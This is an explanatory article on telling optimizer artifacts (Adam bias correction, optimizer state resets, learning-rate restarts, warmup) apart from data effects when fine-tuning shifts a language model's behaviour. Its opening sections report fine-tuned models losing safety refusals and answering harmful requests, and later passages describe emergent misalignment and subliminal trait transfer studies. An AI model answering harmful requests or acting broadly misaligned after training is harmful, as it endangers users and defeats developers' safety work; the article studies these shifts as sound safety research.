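# Separating optimizer artifacts from data effects when a model's behaviour shifts after fine-tuning

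## How further training can change behaviour apart from what the data say

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model, usually on a small dataset and for a particular purpose, such as summarising documents, writing database queries or answering in a house style. It often also changes the model's behaviour in ways nobody asked for. Safety researchers worry most that the model will start to answer harmful requests it used to refuse. Such changes may come from the content of the new data or from the training recipe, which is everything else about the training run, including the optimizer (the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the model), its settings, the number of steps and the numerical precision.

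In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on SamSum, a collection of everyday dialogues with short summaries. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. It is hard to see what in the summaries would cause this. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) even uses a prompt with the same dataset that opens by describing the model as a "helpful, respectful and honest assistant".

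Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two versions of Llama 3 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% before fine-tuning. After training on just 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, their rates rose to 85.7% and 59.6%.

Research on why fine-tuning weakens a model's safety has mostly not examined how the training run was set up. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorts the existing explanations into three groups: those about the model (its safety training reaches only the first few words of an answer), those about the data (some harmless examples resemble the safety examples too closely), and those about the weights (training pushes them out of a safe region). None of the groups centres on learning rate or optimizer settings. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) explains this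 gap by noting that training is expensive, so researchers usually run each experiment once, with one fixed group of settings. It cites conflicting results even on the number of passes through the data, with more passes slightly reducing harmful answers in one case and increasing them in another.

### What happens in a training run

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. Later stages turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses dangerous ones. Fine-tuning is a further stage that adjusts the weights again, using much less data.

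Training consists of lowering the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training text. In the standard form, each token of the desired answer adds −log p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with p = 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6.

The gradient has one entry for each weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, subtracts from each weight its gradient entry times the learning rate, a number that scales each update. Qi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset for every update would take too much computation, so each step uses a batch, a small group of examples. Their batches held 64 examples, and three passes through SamSum took a little over 600 steps.

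Chance also affects the outcome of further training. A run's seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the order of the data and the initial values of any new weights. Two runs with the same data and recipe but different seeds end with different weights, and developers sometimes use this. For the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers ran the middle stage of training twice with different data orders and averaged the resulting weights.

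Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices whose product is added to them. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains almost 16.8 million numbers. For that block, LoRA at rank 32 trains one matrix of 4,096 by 32 and another of 32 by 4,096, whose product has the same shape as the block. Together, the two matrices have 262,144 trainable numbers, one sixty-fourth as many as the block. The training recipe includes both the rank and the factor that scales the product before it is added to the frozen weights.

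### Adam

Most language-model training uses the optimizer that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), or a close relative. (Qi and colleagues used AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.) For every weight, Adam keeps two running averages, m for the gradient g and v for its square. Both start at zero. At step t the update runs as follows:

```
m = b1*m + (1 - b1)*g
v = b2*v + (1 - b2)*g^2

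m_hat = m / (1 - b1^t)
v_hat = v / (1 - b2^t)

weight = weight - lr * m_hat / (sqrt(v_hat) + eps)
```

Here lr is the learning rate and eps is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The numbers b1 and b2 set how much weight older gradients get in the averages. Kingma and Ba suggest 0.9 and 0.999, so m reflects roughly the last ten gradients and v roughly the last thousand.

The two middle lines are the bias correction. Because v starts at zero, it is far too small at first. After one step it equals only 0.001 times g², and dividing by 1 − 0.999, which is also 0.001, restores the right size. The correction fades slowly. The divisor for v is only 0.63 at step 1,000, so the correction matters throughout a 600-step fine-tuning run.

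Adam divides m_hat by the square root of v_hat. If a dataset makes every gradient ten times as large, both grow tenfold and the step stays the same, whereas plain gradient descent would move the weights ten times as far. The data therefore mostly set the direction of Adam's step, and the learning rate sets its approximate maximum size.

The maximum is only approximate because the two averages react at different speeds. Suppose a weight has had a gradient of zero for a long time and then receives a large one. With the default settings, m takes in a tenth of the new gradient at once, while the square root of v takes in only about 3% of it, so the step is 3.2 times the learning rate. Qi and colleagues set b1 to 0.5 instead of 0.9, which would make the same step nearly 16 times the learning rate. This is an extreme case, but it shows how much can depend on a setting that most readers of a safety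 paper would skip.

### The border between two training stages

Training a finished model further usually changes several things at once. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien et al., 2024) describes a typical case. The learning rate fell from 0.0003 to 0.00003 during pre-training, as is common, and the researchers had to raise it again for the model to learn well from new data. This is called a learning-rate restart. They also reset Adam's running averages, its optimizer state, to zero, because people who download an open model often cannot get them. After an optimizer state reset, Adam's first step is about as large as the learning rate allows, however small the gradient. The researchers also changed the data, from one English collection to another or to German web text.

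To make the restart less abrupt, developers usually use warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from near zero over the first steps. In linear warmup over T steps, the rate at step t is t/T of its target. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, tested warmup on several kinds of network, with plain gradient descent and with Adam. They found that its main benefit is that it lets a network tolerate a higher target rate than it otherwise could.

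When Ibrahim and colleagues left out warmup, the loss on held-out text jumped and then recovered. They attributed the jump to the combination of a high initial learning rate, optimizer averages reset to zero, and noisy gradients from unfamiliar text. This explanation is plausible, but every run had the reset and the new data, and only the warmup differed. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of warmup but doesn't show how much the other two factors contributed.

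Large projects routinely change the data and the learning rate at the same time. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports changing the data mixture of a 375-billion-parameter model partway through pre-training and, at the same boundary, warming the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. This is sensible engineering, but if the model's behaviour had shifted at that boundary, the training record alone could not have shown whether the new mixture or the new warmup was responsible.

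The training recipe used before fine-tuning matters too. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models whose earlier stages followed different learning-rate schedules. The models whose learning rate had never decayed performed best after fine-tuning. A fair comparison of two fine-tuning runs therefore has to start from the same model.

### Attribution as a comparison of runs

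Let Y(D,R) be the measured behaviour, for instance the ASR, after training a given starting model on dataset D with recipe R. Since the seed also has some influence, Y is best read as an average over seeds. Two datasets and two recipes make four combinations:

| | Recipe R0 | Recipe R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset D0 | Y(D0,R0) | Y(D0,R1) |
| Dataset D1 | Y(D1,R0) | Y(D1,R1) |

The data effect is the change in Y from swapping the dataset at a fixed recipe. At R0 it is Y(D1,R0) − Y(D0,R0). The optimizer effect is the change from swapping the recipe on a fixed dataset. On D0 it is Y(D0,R1) − Y(D0,R0). (The name is a little narrow, since the recipe includes things like the number of steps.) Nothing guarantees that the data effect at R0 equals the data effect at R1, and the interaction is the difference between them:

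Y(D1,R1) − Y(D1,R0) − Y(D0,R1) + Y(D0,R0)

Epidemiologists have used this formula for decades. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*, call it the interaction contrast and point out that it is symmetric. Here, that means the amount by which the data effect changes between recipes equals the amount by which the optimizer effect changes between datasets. The contrast is zero only when the data effect doesn't depend on the recipe and the optimizer effect doesn't depend on the dataset.

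VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use the example of smoking and asbestos. The risk of lung cancer was 1.1 in 1,000 for people with neither exposure, 6.7 with asbestos alone, 9.5 with smoking alone and 45.0 with both. The interaction is 45.0 − 9.5 − 6.7 + 1.1 = 29.9 in 1,000. Most of the risk for a smoker exposed to asbestos therefore comes from the combination and can't be assigned to either exposure alone.

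Whether the interaction is positive or negative depends on the scale. Smoking multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos by 6.1, but the two together multiply it by 40.9, which is less than 8.6 times 6.1. The interaction is therefore negative in ratios, although it is positive in differences. VanderWeele and Knol add that if both factors have any effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales, so saying only that an interaction exists tells the reader almost nothing. They recommend always looking at differences, because these show how many people are affected. The same reasoning favours percentage points for the ASR. Rises from 1% to 2% and from 20% to 40% are both doublings, but the second means twenty times as many additional harmful answers.

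Most reports of lost refusals contain none of these comparisons. They compare one fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning, and that earlier model is not in the table at all, since it has had no further training. Call its behaviour Y*. Then

Y(D1,R1) − Y* = [Y(D0,R0) − Y*] + data effect at R0 + optimizer effect on D0 + interaction

For SamSum, the left side is 21.9 percentage points. The right side has four unknown terms, the first of which is the effect of further training even with the comparison dataset and recipe. Dialogue summaries may erode refusals under any recipe, or this recipe may erode them with any data. The damage may also occur only when these summaries are combined with this recipe. All three explanations are consistent with the 21.9 points, and repeating the run with more seeds would measure that figure more precisely without distinguishing between them.

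A study that varies the data but keeps the training recipe fixed can still reveal a good deal, as research on emergent misalignment shows. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. In the original case, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on thirteen datasets that produce the effect. For twelve of these datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with well-behaved answers, using the same configuration and seed. The controls showed almost no misalignment. This is good evidence of a data effect at the one recipe they tested, which was a single pass through the data with a learning rate of 0.00001. The effect at other recipes remains unknown. In *What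 Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) criticise many claims about which data misalign a model for overlooking settings as simple as the learning rate.

### What counts as an artifact

Shifts cannot be sorted into artifacts caused by the optimizer and real changes caused by the data, because every update depends on both. Adam takes the gradient on a batch of examples, then scales and smooths it. Without examples the weights would not move, apart from AdamW's slight shrinkage of them. Within a single step, the contributions of the data and the optimizer multiply, so the update cannot be divided into a part from each.

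An optimizer artifact is a behavioural shift that disappears under another reasonable recipe that learns the same task equally well. The second recipe has to reach the same training loss or task score because a learning rate of zero would preserve every refusal but teach the model nothing about summaries, and a very low rate might only delay the damage. For SamSum, Qi and colleagues scored the summaries by their word overlap with reference summaries, and fine-tuning raised the score from 25.5% to 51.7%. Another recipe has to come close to 51.7% before its attack success rate can be fairly compared with the original's. By this test, much of the SamSum shift was an artifact, since adding ten steps of warmup removed most of it without making the summaries worse.

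The definition is asymmetric, because one suitable recipe that removes the shift is enough to show an artifact, whereas a shift that survives five recipes might still vanish under a sixth. The data can also contribute to an artifact, since a recipe may cause the shift with some datasets and not with others, and the interaction measures this dependence. A shift is no less dangerous for being an artifact, because a company that releases a model trained with the bad recipe still releases a model that answers harmful requests. But the company can keep its dataset and train again with different settings, whereas it would have to revisit the data if the shift survived every reasonable recipe.

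## Optimizer state resets: failed BERT fine-tuning blamed on small datasets

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, was the usual starting point for text classifiers for several years. Researchers added a small output layer and fine-tuned the whole model on labelled examples, such as pairs of sentences marked as paraphrases or not. On datasets of a few thousand examples, the same data and settings could produce a good classifier with one random seed and a model no better than guessing with another.

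BERT's developers noticed the problem and dealt with it by fine-tuning several times and keeping the best run. Other researchers mostly blamed the data. Some thought a few thousand examples were too few for such a large model. Others suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys what the model learned before. Mixout, one remedy, randomly returned weights to their pre-trained values during fine-tuning to reduce forgetting.

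To measure how much chance contributed, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the large version of BERT a total of 2,100 times on four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, changing only the random seeds. Earlier studies had generally used a single seed for everything random. Dodge and colleagues used one seed for the initial values of the output layer and another for the order of the training examples. They ran every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on each of three small datasets, and of 15 seeds of each kind on a larger one.

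One of the small datasets was RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples and asks whether one sentence follows from another. The standard deviation of accuracy on RTE was 6.9 percentage points. It averaged 6.6 points with the initial values fixed and 6.7 with the data order fixed. Dodge and colleagues concluded that the two sources contribute about equally. But neither contributes much alone, since fixing either one reduces the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by only about a tenth or less. Most of the variance comes from particular pairings of initial values and data order, or from other randomness in the computation, and these can't be separated with only one run per pairing.

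Part of the spread came from failed runs, which scored about as well as always giving the most common answer. All 2,100 runs used the same optimizer, so the grid could not show whether it caused the failures.

### The missing bias correction

These runs all began with Adam's averages at zero, as after an optimizer state reset. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that the version of Adam commonly used for BERT left out the bias correction, which compensates for starting at zero. BERT's developers had introduced this omission, and it spread through popular software libraries into many studies, including the one by Dodge and colleagues.

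Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with and without the correction, using 50 seeds on each of four datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs ended below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing. The correction made results vary much less across seeds. The uncorrected runs also had a higher average training loss, so the failed models had not even learned their training examples. A model with too little data usually has a low training loss instead, but does poorly on new examples.

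The correction made no difference on the full MNLI dataset, which is far larger. Three passes through RTE take only about 234 steps at the study's batch size of 32, so the whole run falls in the period when the correction matters, while most of an MNLI run comes later. The small-dataset theory looked convincing because dataset size did predict failure, but it did so by determining the number of steps.

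Another of their experiments held the data fixed at 1,000 MNLI examples and used the corrected optimizer. Three passes, or 96 steps, gave an average accuracy of 52.2%, and training longer on the same examples raised it to 67.5%.

The researchers also retested earlier remedies with the corrected optimizer. Fine-tuning first on a large related task still helped consistently. The other remedies, including Mixout, gave smaller gains than originally reported, and sometimes none. Mixout's earlier success, which had seemed to support the forgetting theory, may have come partly from compensating for the correction missing from the original optimizer.

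### Testing the data explanations

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both data explanations in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. To test dataset size, they drew 1,000 examples from each of three datasets and fine-tuned BERT with 25 seeds. After the usual three passes, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, the spread in results across seeds returned almost to its full-dataset level, and only one run failed across the three datasets.

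Average accuracy was still lower than with the full datasets. Having fewer examples made the models worse at the task, which is a data effect, while the failures came from having fewer training steps. A study that only compared small datasets with large ones would have mixed the two effects.

To examine forgetting, Mosbach and colleagues took three failed and three successful runs on RTE and measured how well each model could still predict ordinary text. The failed models had lost much more of this ability, though replacing roughly the top ten of their 24 layers with the pre-trained versions often restored it. The training loss of failed runs had stayed near 0.69, which is the loss from assigning equal probability to two answers. These models had learned nothing about the new task, so learning it could not have caused the forgetting. The researchers concluded that the failed optimization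 was the cause. In those runs, the gradients in the lower layers had almost vanished, while the top layers kept changing.

In their own recipe, they restored the bias correction and trained for 20 passes over the data instead of three. The table gives the mean score over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Dataset | Default recipe | Corrected Adam, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
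| MRPC (F1 score) | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA (correlation × 100) | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

The default RTE runs look fairly stable only because so many of them failed. Their mean is below the 53% a model would get by always giving the most common answer. The table combines two changes to the recipe, but in a separate comparison on RTE, leaving out the correction clearly hurt three-pass runs. Training longer with a smaller learning rate also made fine-tuning much more stable.

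Successful models with nearly the same training loss still differed noticeably in accuracy on new examples, so failed optimization doesn't explain all of the variation. But the failures themselves were an optimizer artifact, because they disappeared when a different training recipe helped the models learn the task better.

### Step sizes after a reset

The size of the problem follows from Adam's equations. Suppose that after a reset a weight has the same gradient g at every step, and ignore the tiny constant eps. With bias correction, m_hat equals g and v_hat equals g², so the step is

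lr × g / √(g²) = lr × sign(g)

Every weight therefore moves by the full learning rate. Without the correction, step t has size

lr × (1 − b1^t) / √(1 − b2^t)

With b1 = 0.9 and b2 = 0.999, the first step is 0.1/√0.001 = 3.16 times the learning rate. The steps then grow because m approaches its long-run value much faster than v does. They peak at about 6.6 times the learning rate at step 12 and are still 1.6 times too large at step 500. The BERT studies used warmup over the first tenth of each run, but on a 234-step run warmup ends around step 23, when the steps are still about 6 times the learning rate.

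The formula also fits Mosbach and colleagues' finding that the correction mattered less for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They trained RoBERTa with b2 = 0.98, for which the uncorrected step peaks at only 1.6 times the learning rate.

Resetting the optimizer state changes training even with bias correction. In a long run, many weights have gradients that are mostly noise and keep changing sign. These gradients largely cancel in m, so the typical step is about √((1 − b1)/(1 + b1)) = 0.23 times the learning rate. The first step after a reset has no earlier gradients to average with, so it is more than four times the usual size for such a weight. By step 10, the typical size has fallen to about a third of the learning rate.

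### Keeping the old state

Carrying the averages over into the new stage is not neutral either. Suppose a weight's gradient was 1 for a long time and becomes 10 when the data change. After k steps on the new data,

m = 10 − 9 × 0.9^k and v = 100 − 99 × 0.999^k

The first step is 1.9/√1.099 = 1.8 times the learning rate, and the steps peak at about 5.2 times the learning rate at step 17. A corrected reset would have kept every step equal to the learning rate. If the gradient instead shrinks to a tenth of its old size, v stays far too large and the steps soon fall to about a tenth of the learning rate, so the reset produces the larger steps.

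| State at the start of the new stage | b2 | First step (× lr) | Largest step (× lr) | Step 500 (× lr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, with correction | 0.999 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reset, without correction | 0.999 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Kept, gradients ten times larger | 0.999 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Kept, gradients ten times smaller | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Kept, gradients ten times larger | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

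These figures assume steady gradients, which real training never has, but they show how strongly the result depends on b2. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) proves that the first step after a very large jump in the gradient approaches (1 − b1)/√(1 − b2) times the learning rate, or 3.16 times with the default settings. Adam without bias correction gives the same figure because its moment estimates start at zero, just as they would be after a long history of zero gradients.

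Lowering b2 shortens the lag. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) cites reinforcement-learning studies in which bringing b1 and b2 closer together reduced some of the failures that follow sudden gradient changes.

Storing the averages in fewer bits saves memory but can make the lag much longer. In *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) calculate that with b2 = 0.999 and the common 16-bit format BF16, about 95% of the updates to v are too small to change the stored number. By their formula, v then reflects roughly the last 18,500 steps instead of the last thousand. In their pre-training experiments, resets helped substantially at this precision or lower and often much less at full precision. The same comparison of kept and reset state could therefore give different results depending on the precision of the stored averages.

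*COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example of stale averages. It describes a system that changes the batch size during pre-training, tested on models with 3 to 32 billion weights. When the system doubles the batch size, it also multiplies the learning rate by √2. The training loss sometimes jumped at these changes and recovered within a few steps. Sakip and colleagues attribute the jumps to v, which still reflects the old gradient scale and makes the steps too large until it catches up. The quick recovery fits their b2 of 0.95, which makes v average over only about the last 20 steps.

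The explanation is incomplete, however. A larger batch averages out more noise, which usually makes gradients smaller, in which case the old v is too large and shrinks the steps. The old v could contribute to a jump only in combination with the higher learning rate, or if the gradients grew after the change. Repeating a run with the averages reset at each change of batch size, or without raising the learning rate, would help determine whether it did.

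### Experiments with kept and reset state

No published experiment appears to test whether resetting the optimizer state at the start of fine-tuning, rather than keeping it, changes a language model's refusals or values. Existing comparisons mostly measure loss or general ability, and most find little lasting difference.

Ibrahim and colleagues, whose main runs all reset the state, tested this choice in an appendix. They continued training a model with 405 million weights on a new text collection after it had been trained on 300 billion tokens of another. The runs that kept the state and those that reset it differed slightly at first, but after 40 billion tokens the gap between their losses was small enough that chance could explain it. The researchers expected this because b2 was 0.95. With that setting, 0.6% of the old v remains after 100 steps, whereas 90% would remain with 0.999.

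*Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) likewise reports a negligible difference in test accuracy between continued pre-training runs with either optimizer state. In *MISA* (2025), researchers trained Llama 3 8B a few layers at a time and either kept or cleared each layer's state while it was inactive. The choice did not significantly affect the loss in fine-tuning on mathematics problems. In pre-training, keeping the state made the model worse, which the researchers could not explain.

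A similar final loss does not guarantee similar behaviour, and the differences may be greatest early on. Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026), in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, showed this in very small networks that reconstruct two signals. They trained the two networks in each pair differently until both favoured the same signal with almost equal accuracy, then gave both the same ten updates favouring the other signal. When Adam's state was kept, one network shifted 0.195 further than the other on an index of relative accuracy that runs from −1 to 1. Resetting Adam reduced the gap to 0.010. Even without the reset, the main pair reached similar relative accuracy by update 500. Fine-tuning runs are often about that short, so a developer may stop one before such a difference disappears.

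*Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) comes closest to measuring values. It studies subliminal trait transfer, where a model picks up a trait, such as a preference, from training data that never mentions it. The researchers removed the source data and followed its influence through later training. In one experiment with a Qwen model, they traced 89.9% of this influence at a lag of 24 to Adam's m and 10.6% to the weights (v had a slightly negative share). A difference in m does not affect the model's answers when the data stops, but later updates turn it into weight changes. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.2-1B.

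Keeping the optimizer's running averages makes it harder to separate the effects of the data from those of the training recipe. The averages are computed from gradients on the previous dataset, so the run continues to learn from that data for a short while. Resetting them removes this influence along with the old step sizes.

In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing optimizers between training stages matters. They pre-trained models of 1.2 billion weights with seven mixtures of AdamW and a newer optimizer called Muon, then fine-tuned each model with the same seven mixtures. For benchmark scores, the interaction between the two stages was mostly no larger than the variation between seeds. When they continued pre-training instead, keeping the same optimizer seemed to help if every run used the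 same learning rate. This benefit vanished once they tuned the rate for each pairing, so the apparent harm from switching came from a badly tuned learning rate.

### The kept-versus-reset control

To find out whether a reset changes a model's behaviour, a researcher needs two runs with the same starting weights, data, data order and learning-rate schedule. The kept run loads Adam's old averages and step counter, and the reset run sets them to zero. The difference in behaviour, Y(D, reset) − Y(D, kept), is the optimizer effect of the reset on dataset D. A shift caused by the old averages should be absent from the reset run, and one caused by the reset should be absent from the kept run. A shift that appears equally in both must come from something else, such as the data or the learning rate.

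Attributing a shift to the data takes four runs, pairing the inherited and reset optimizer states with each of two datasets. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same logic to models of brain recordings, testing whether continuing to train on a labelled task is better than dropping the labels. Keeping the labels gave an advantage of 0.114 on one dataset and 0.246 on another with the inherited optimizer state, and 0.129 and 0.201 after a reset. The inherited state was therefore not the source of the advantage, though this check used only one seed.

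To study safety, the researcher should measure refusals in the first few dozen steps as well as at the end, because the step sizes differ most early on. The final comparison should again be at equal training loss.

If the two runs differ, the control alone does not show why, because a reset changes both the size and the direction of the steps. Swapping one average at a time can narrow down the cause. When Takahashi and colleagues swapped only v between their networks, the one that had shifted less shifted more. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026), researchers combined the weights of two trained networks and continued training with either a reset optimizer state, the first network's averages or the second's. Their main effect persisted in all three cases, so they attributed it to the weights.

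The control also needs several data orders, partly because of Adam's averages. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate, reordering the same batches hardly changes where a short run ends. Under Adam, each gradient keeps affecting updates through m for many steps, so one that arrives near the end has less time to take effect. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculates that over 16 steps a gradient's weight falls from 0.815 if it comes first to 0.100 if it comes last.

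Sweeney also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 data orders for each. Comparing one run from each mixture gave the wrong sign 16.5% of the time at a learning rate of 0.00005 and 43.7% of the time at 0.0002, which is little better than chance. By Sweeney's formula, a reliable comparison would need about 8 orders per mixture at the lower rate and about 170 at the higher one.

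The old optimizer state is often the hardest part to get, since open models are rarely released with it. For a model with 7 billion weights, Adam's two averages take up 56 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. A researcher could approximate the missing averages by running Adam for a few thousand steps, with the learning rate set to zero, on text like that of the earlier stage. This fills both averages without changing the weights. The matrices LoRA adds are new and have no earlier optimizer state, so keeping and resetting the state can't be compared at the start of fine-tuning.

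## Learning-rate restarts: continued pre-training on unchanged data

When developers move a model to new text and reset the optimizer state, they usually restart the learning rate too. The loss on the old text then goes up. The new text could cause this by displacing what the model knew, but the restart could also be the cause, because the loss starts to rise just as the learning rate increases.

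The control is to raise the learning rate in the same way but keep training on the old data. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) took Pythia 410M, an open model trained on about 300 billion tokens of the mostly English text collection the Pile, raised the learning rate, and trained it on another 50 billion tokens of the Pile. The loss on held-out Pile text rose, much as it had when they moved the model to SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources.

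When training continued on the Pile, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on the Pile and on SlimPajama rose and fell together in a linear relationship. When training moved to SlimPajama, this relationship no longer held. Gupta and colleagues suggest that restarting the learning rate on the old data pushes the model out of a low point in the loss, and that the model moves back towards the same low point as the rate falls.

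### How much of the rise comes from the restart

Ibrahim and colleagues, largely the same team, repeated the control in 2024 and quantified the effect. Their 405-million-parameter model had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. The learning rate warmed up over the first 1% of steps, then fell from 0.0003 to 0.00003 along a cosine curve. For the restart, they reset Adam's averages and ran a schedule of the same shape over another 300 billion tokens, either of the Pile or of SlimPajama. They also tried a peak learning rate of 0.0006. The table gives the largest rise in held-out Pile loss above its starting value.

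| Peak learning rate | Stayed on the Pile | Moved to SlimPajama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.0006 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

A rise of 0.10 in loss makes perplexity about 11% higher, and a rise of 0.35 makes it about 42% higher. If the effects of the restart and the new text simply add, the restart accounts for roughly 0.10 of the 0.35 and the new text for the other 0.25.

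The 0.25 is the data effect at the raised learning rate, and reading it that way requires no assumption. Applying the 0.10 to both datasets assumes that the restart has the same effect on SlimPajama as it had on the Pile. A high learning rate might do more damage when the gradients come from unfamiliar text, in which case part of the 0.25 would exist only because of the restart. The equal differences in the table don't rule this out, because all four runs restarted.

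The missing comparison is a run on SlimPajama with the learning rate left at 0.00003. If its Pile loss had risen by 0.25 at the step where the restarted run peaked, the two causes would add. A smaller rise would mean that they amplify each other. (This takes for granted that staying on the Pile at the low rate changes almost nothing, which a fourth run could confirm.)

Ibrahim and colleagues trained one model on SlimPajama at the low rate and another on German web text, and they report the final losses. The next table shows how far the final Pile loss was above the starting model's 2.17.

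| New data | Rate kept at 0.00003 | Rate raised to 0.0003 | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| German web text | 1.05 | 1.39 | 0.34 |

On SlimPajama, nearly all of the final rise happened without a restart, while on German text, raising the rate added 0.34. The interaction between restart and dataset is 0.32, although the German runs were also shorter, at 200 billion tokens instead of 300 billion. A researcher can't measure the rise a restart causes on one dataset and subtract it from a run on another.

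The restarted models also learned the new text better, with a final loss on German of 1.11 instead of 1.21. This extra learning may have caused some of the extra forgetting, but only a comparison at equal training loss could settle that. Each figure comes from a single seed. Ibrahim and colleagues expect little variation between seeds because their batches held more than two million tokens, but they did not test this.

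Changing the data while keeping the restart had a much larger effect. When 5% of the training text came from the Pile and the rest from SlimPajama, the final increase in Pile loss was 0.06, compared with 0.27 without any Pile text. When the new text was German, taking 25% of the training text from the Pile reduced the increase from 1.39 to 0.16. Most of the lasting increase therefore depended on leaving out the old text.

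### Learning rate inside the data effect

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, explain why the two causes need not add. They compared each run that switched datasets with one that stayed on the old data under the same learning-rate schedule. The gap between the two loss curves is the data effect at every step, with the restart already taken out. In models of 106 million to 1.7 billion weights, the gap followed the formula

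gap = B × (1 − (1 + E × S)^(−β))

where S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps since the switch, and B, E and β are positive constants fitted to the runs. The gap starts at zero and grows towards B. A model trained at 0.0003 accumulates S ten times as fast as one trained at 0.00003, so the same text moves its loss further by any given step. The data effect itself therefore depends on the learning rate.

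This fits the German runs, where the restarted model's S was about 5.5 times that of the model kept at the low rate. It fits the peaks less well, because doubling the peak rate should have widened the gap between the Pile and SlimPajama, but the gap was 0.25 both times. The reported peaks are a weak test of the formula, though, since they look rounded and may have come at different steps.

### Why the length of warmup hardly mattered

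Gupta and colleagues expected a longer warmup to smooth the move to new data and improve the final model. They tried warmups of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2% of a 297-billion-token run on SlimPajama, so the longest lasted about 6 billion tokens. After 50 billion tokens, all four runs had about the same perplexity on both new and old text. Without warmup, the loss spiked briefly in the first few steps, as Ibrahim and colleagues also found.

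A formula from Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, accounts for most of this. (Annealing here means lowering the learning rate.) It gives the loss at any step of a run on one kind of data:

```
loss = L0 + A * S1^(-a) - C * S2
```

S1 is the sum of all learning rates so far and represents the total amount of training. S2 grows when the learning rate falls and shrinks when it rises. Each change affects S2 gradually, with a decay factor of 0.999 per step, so a change of size d eventually alters S2 by d/(1 − 0.999), or 1,000d.

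In their main experiment, Tissue and colleagues fitted C at 0.411. Raising the rate from 0.00003 to 0.0003 lowers S2 by 0.27, so the loss should rise by 0.411 × 0.27 = 0.11. With a peak of 0.0006, the predicted rise is 0.23. Ibrahim and colleagues measured rises of 0.1 and 0.2 on unchanged data. The close agreement is partly luck, because C was fitted to a different model trained on different text. However, the second rise should be about twice the first whatever the value of C.

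When the learning rate falls again, S2 recovers and the rise in loss disappears. S1 has grown meanwhile, so the loss should end slightly lower than before the restart. The length of the warmup has little effect on either sum, because the rate starts and peaks at the same values and even the 2% warmup loses only about 3 billion tokens' worth of training at the full rate.

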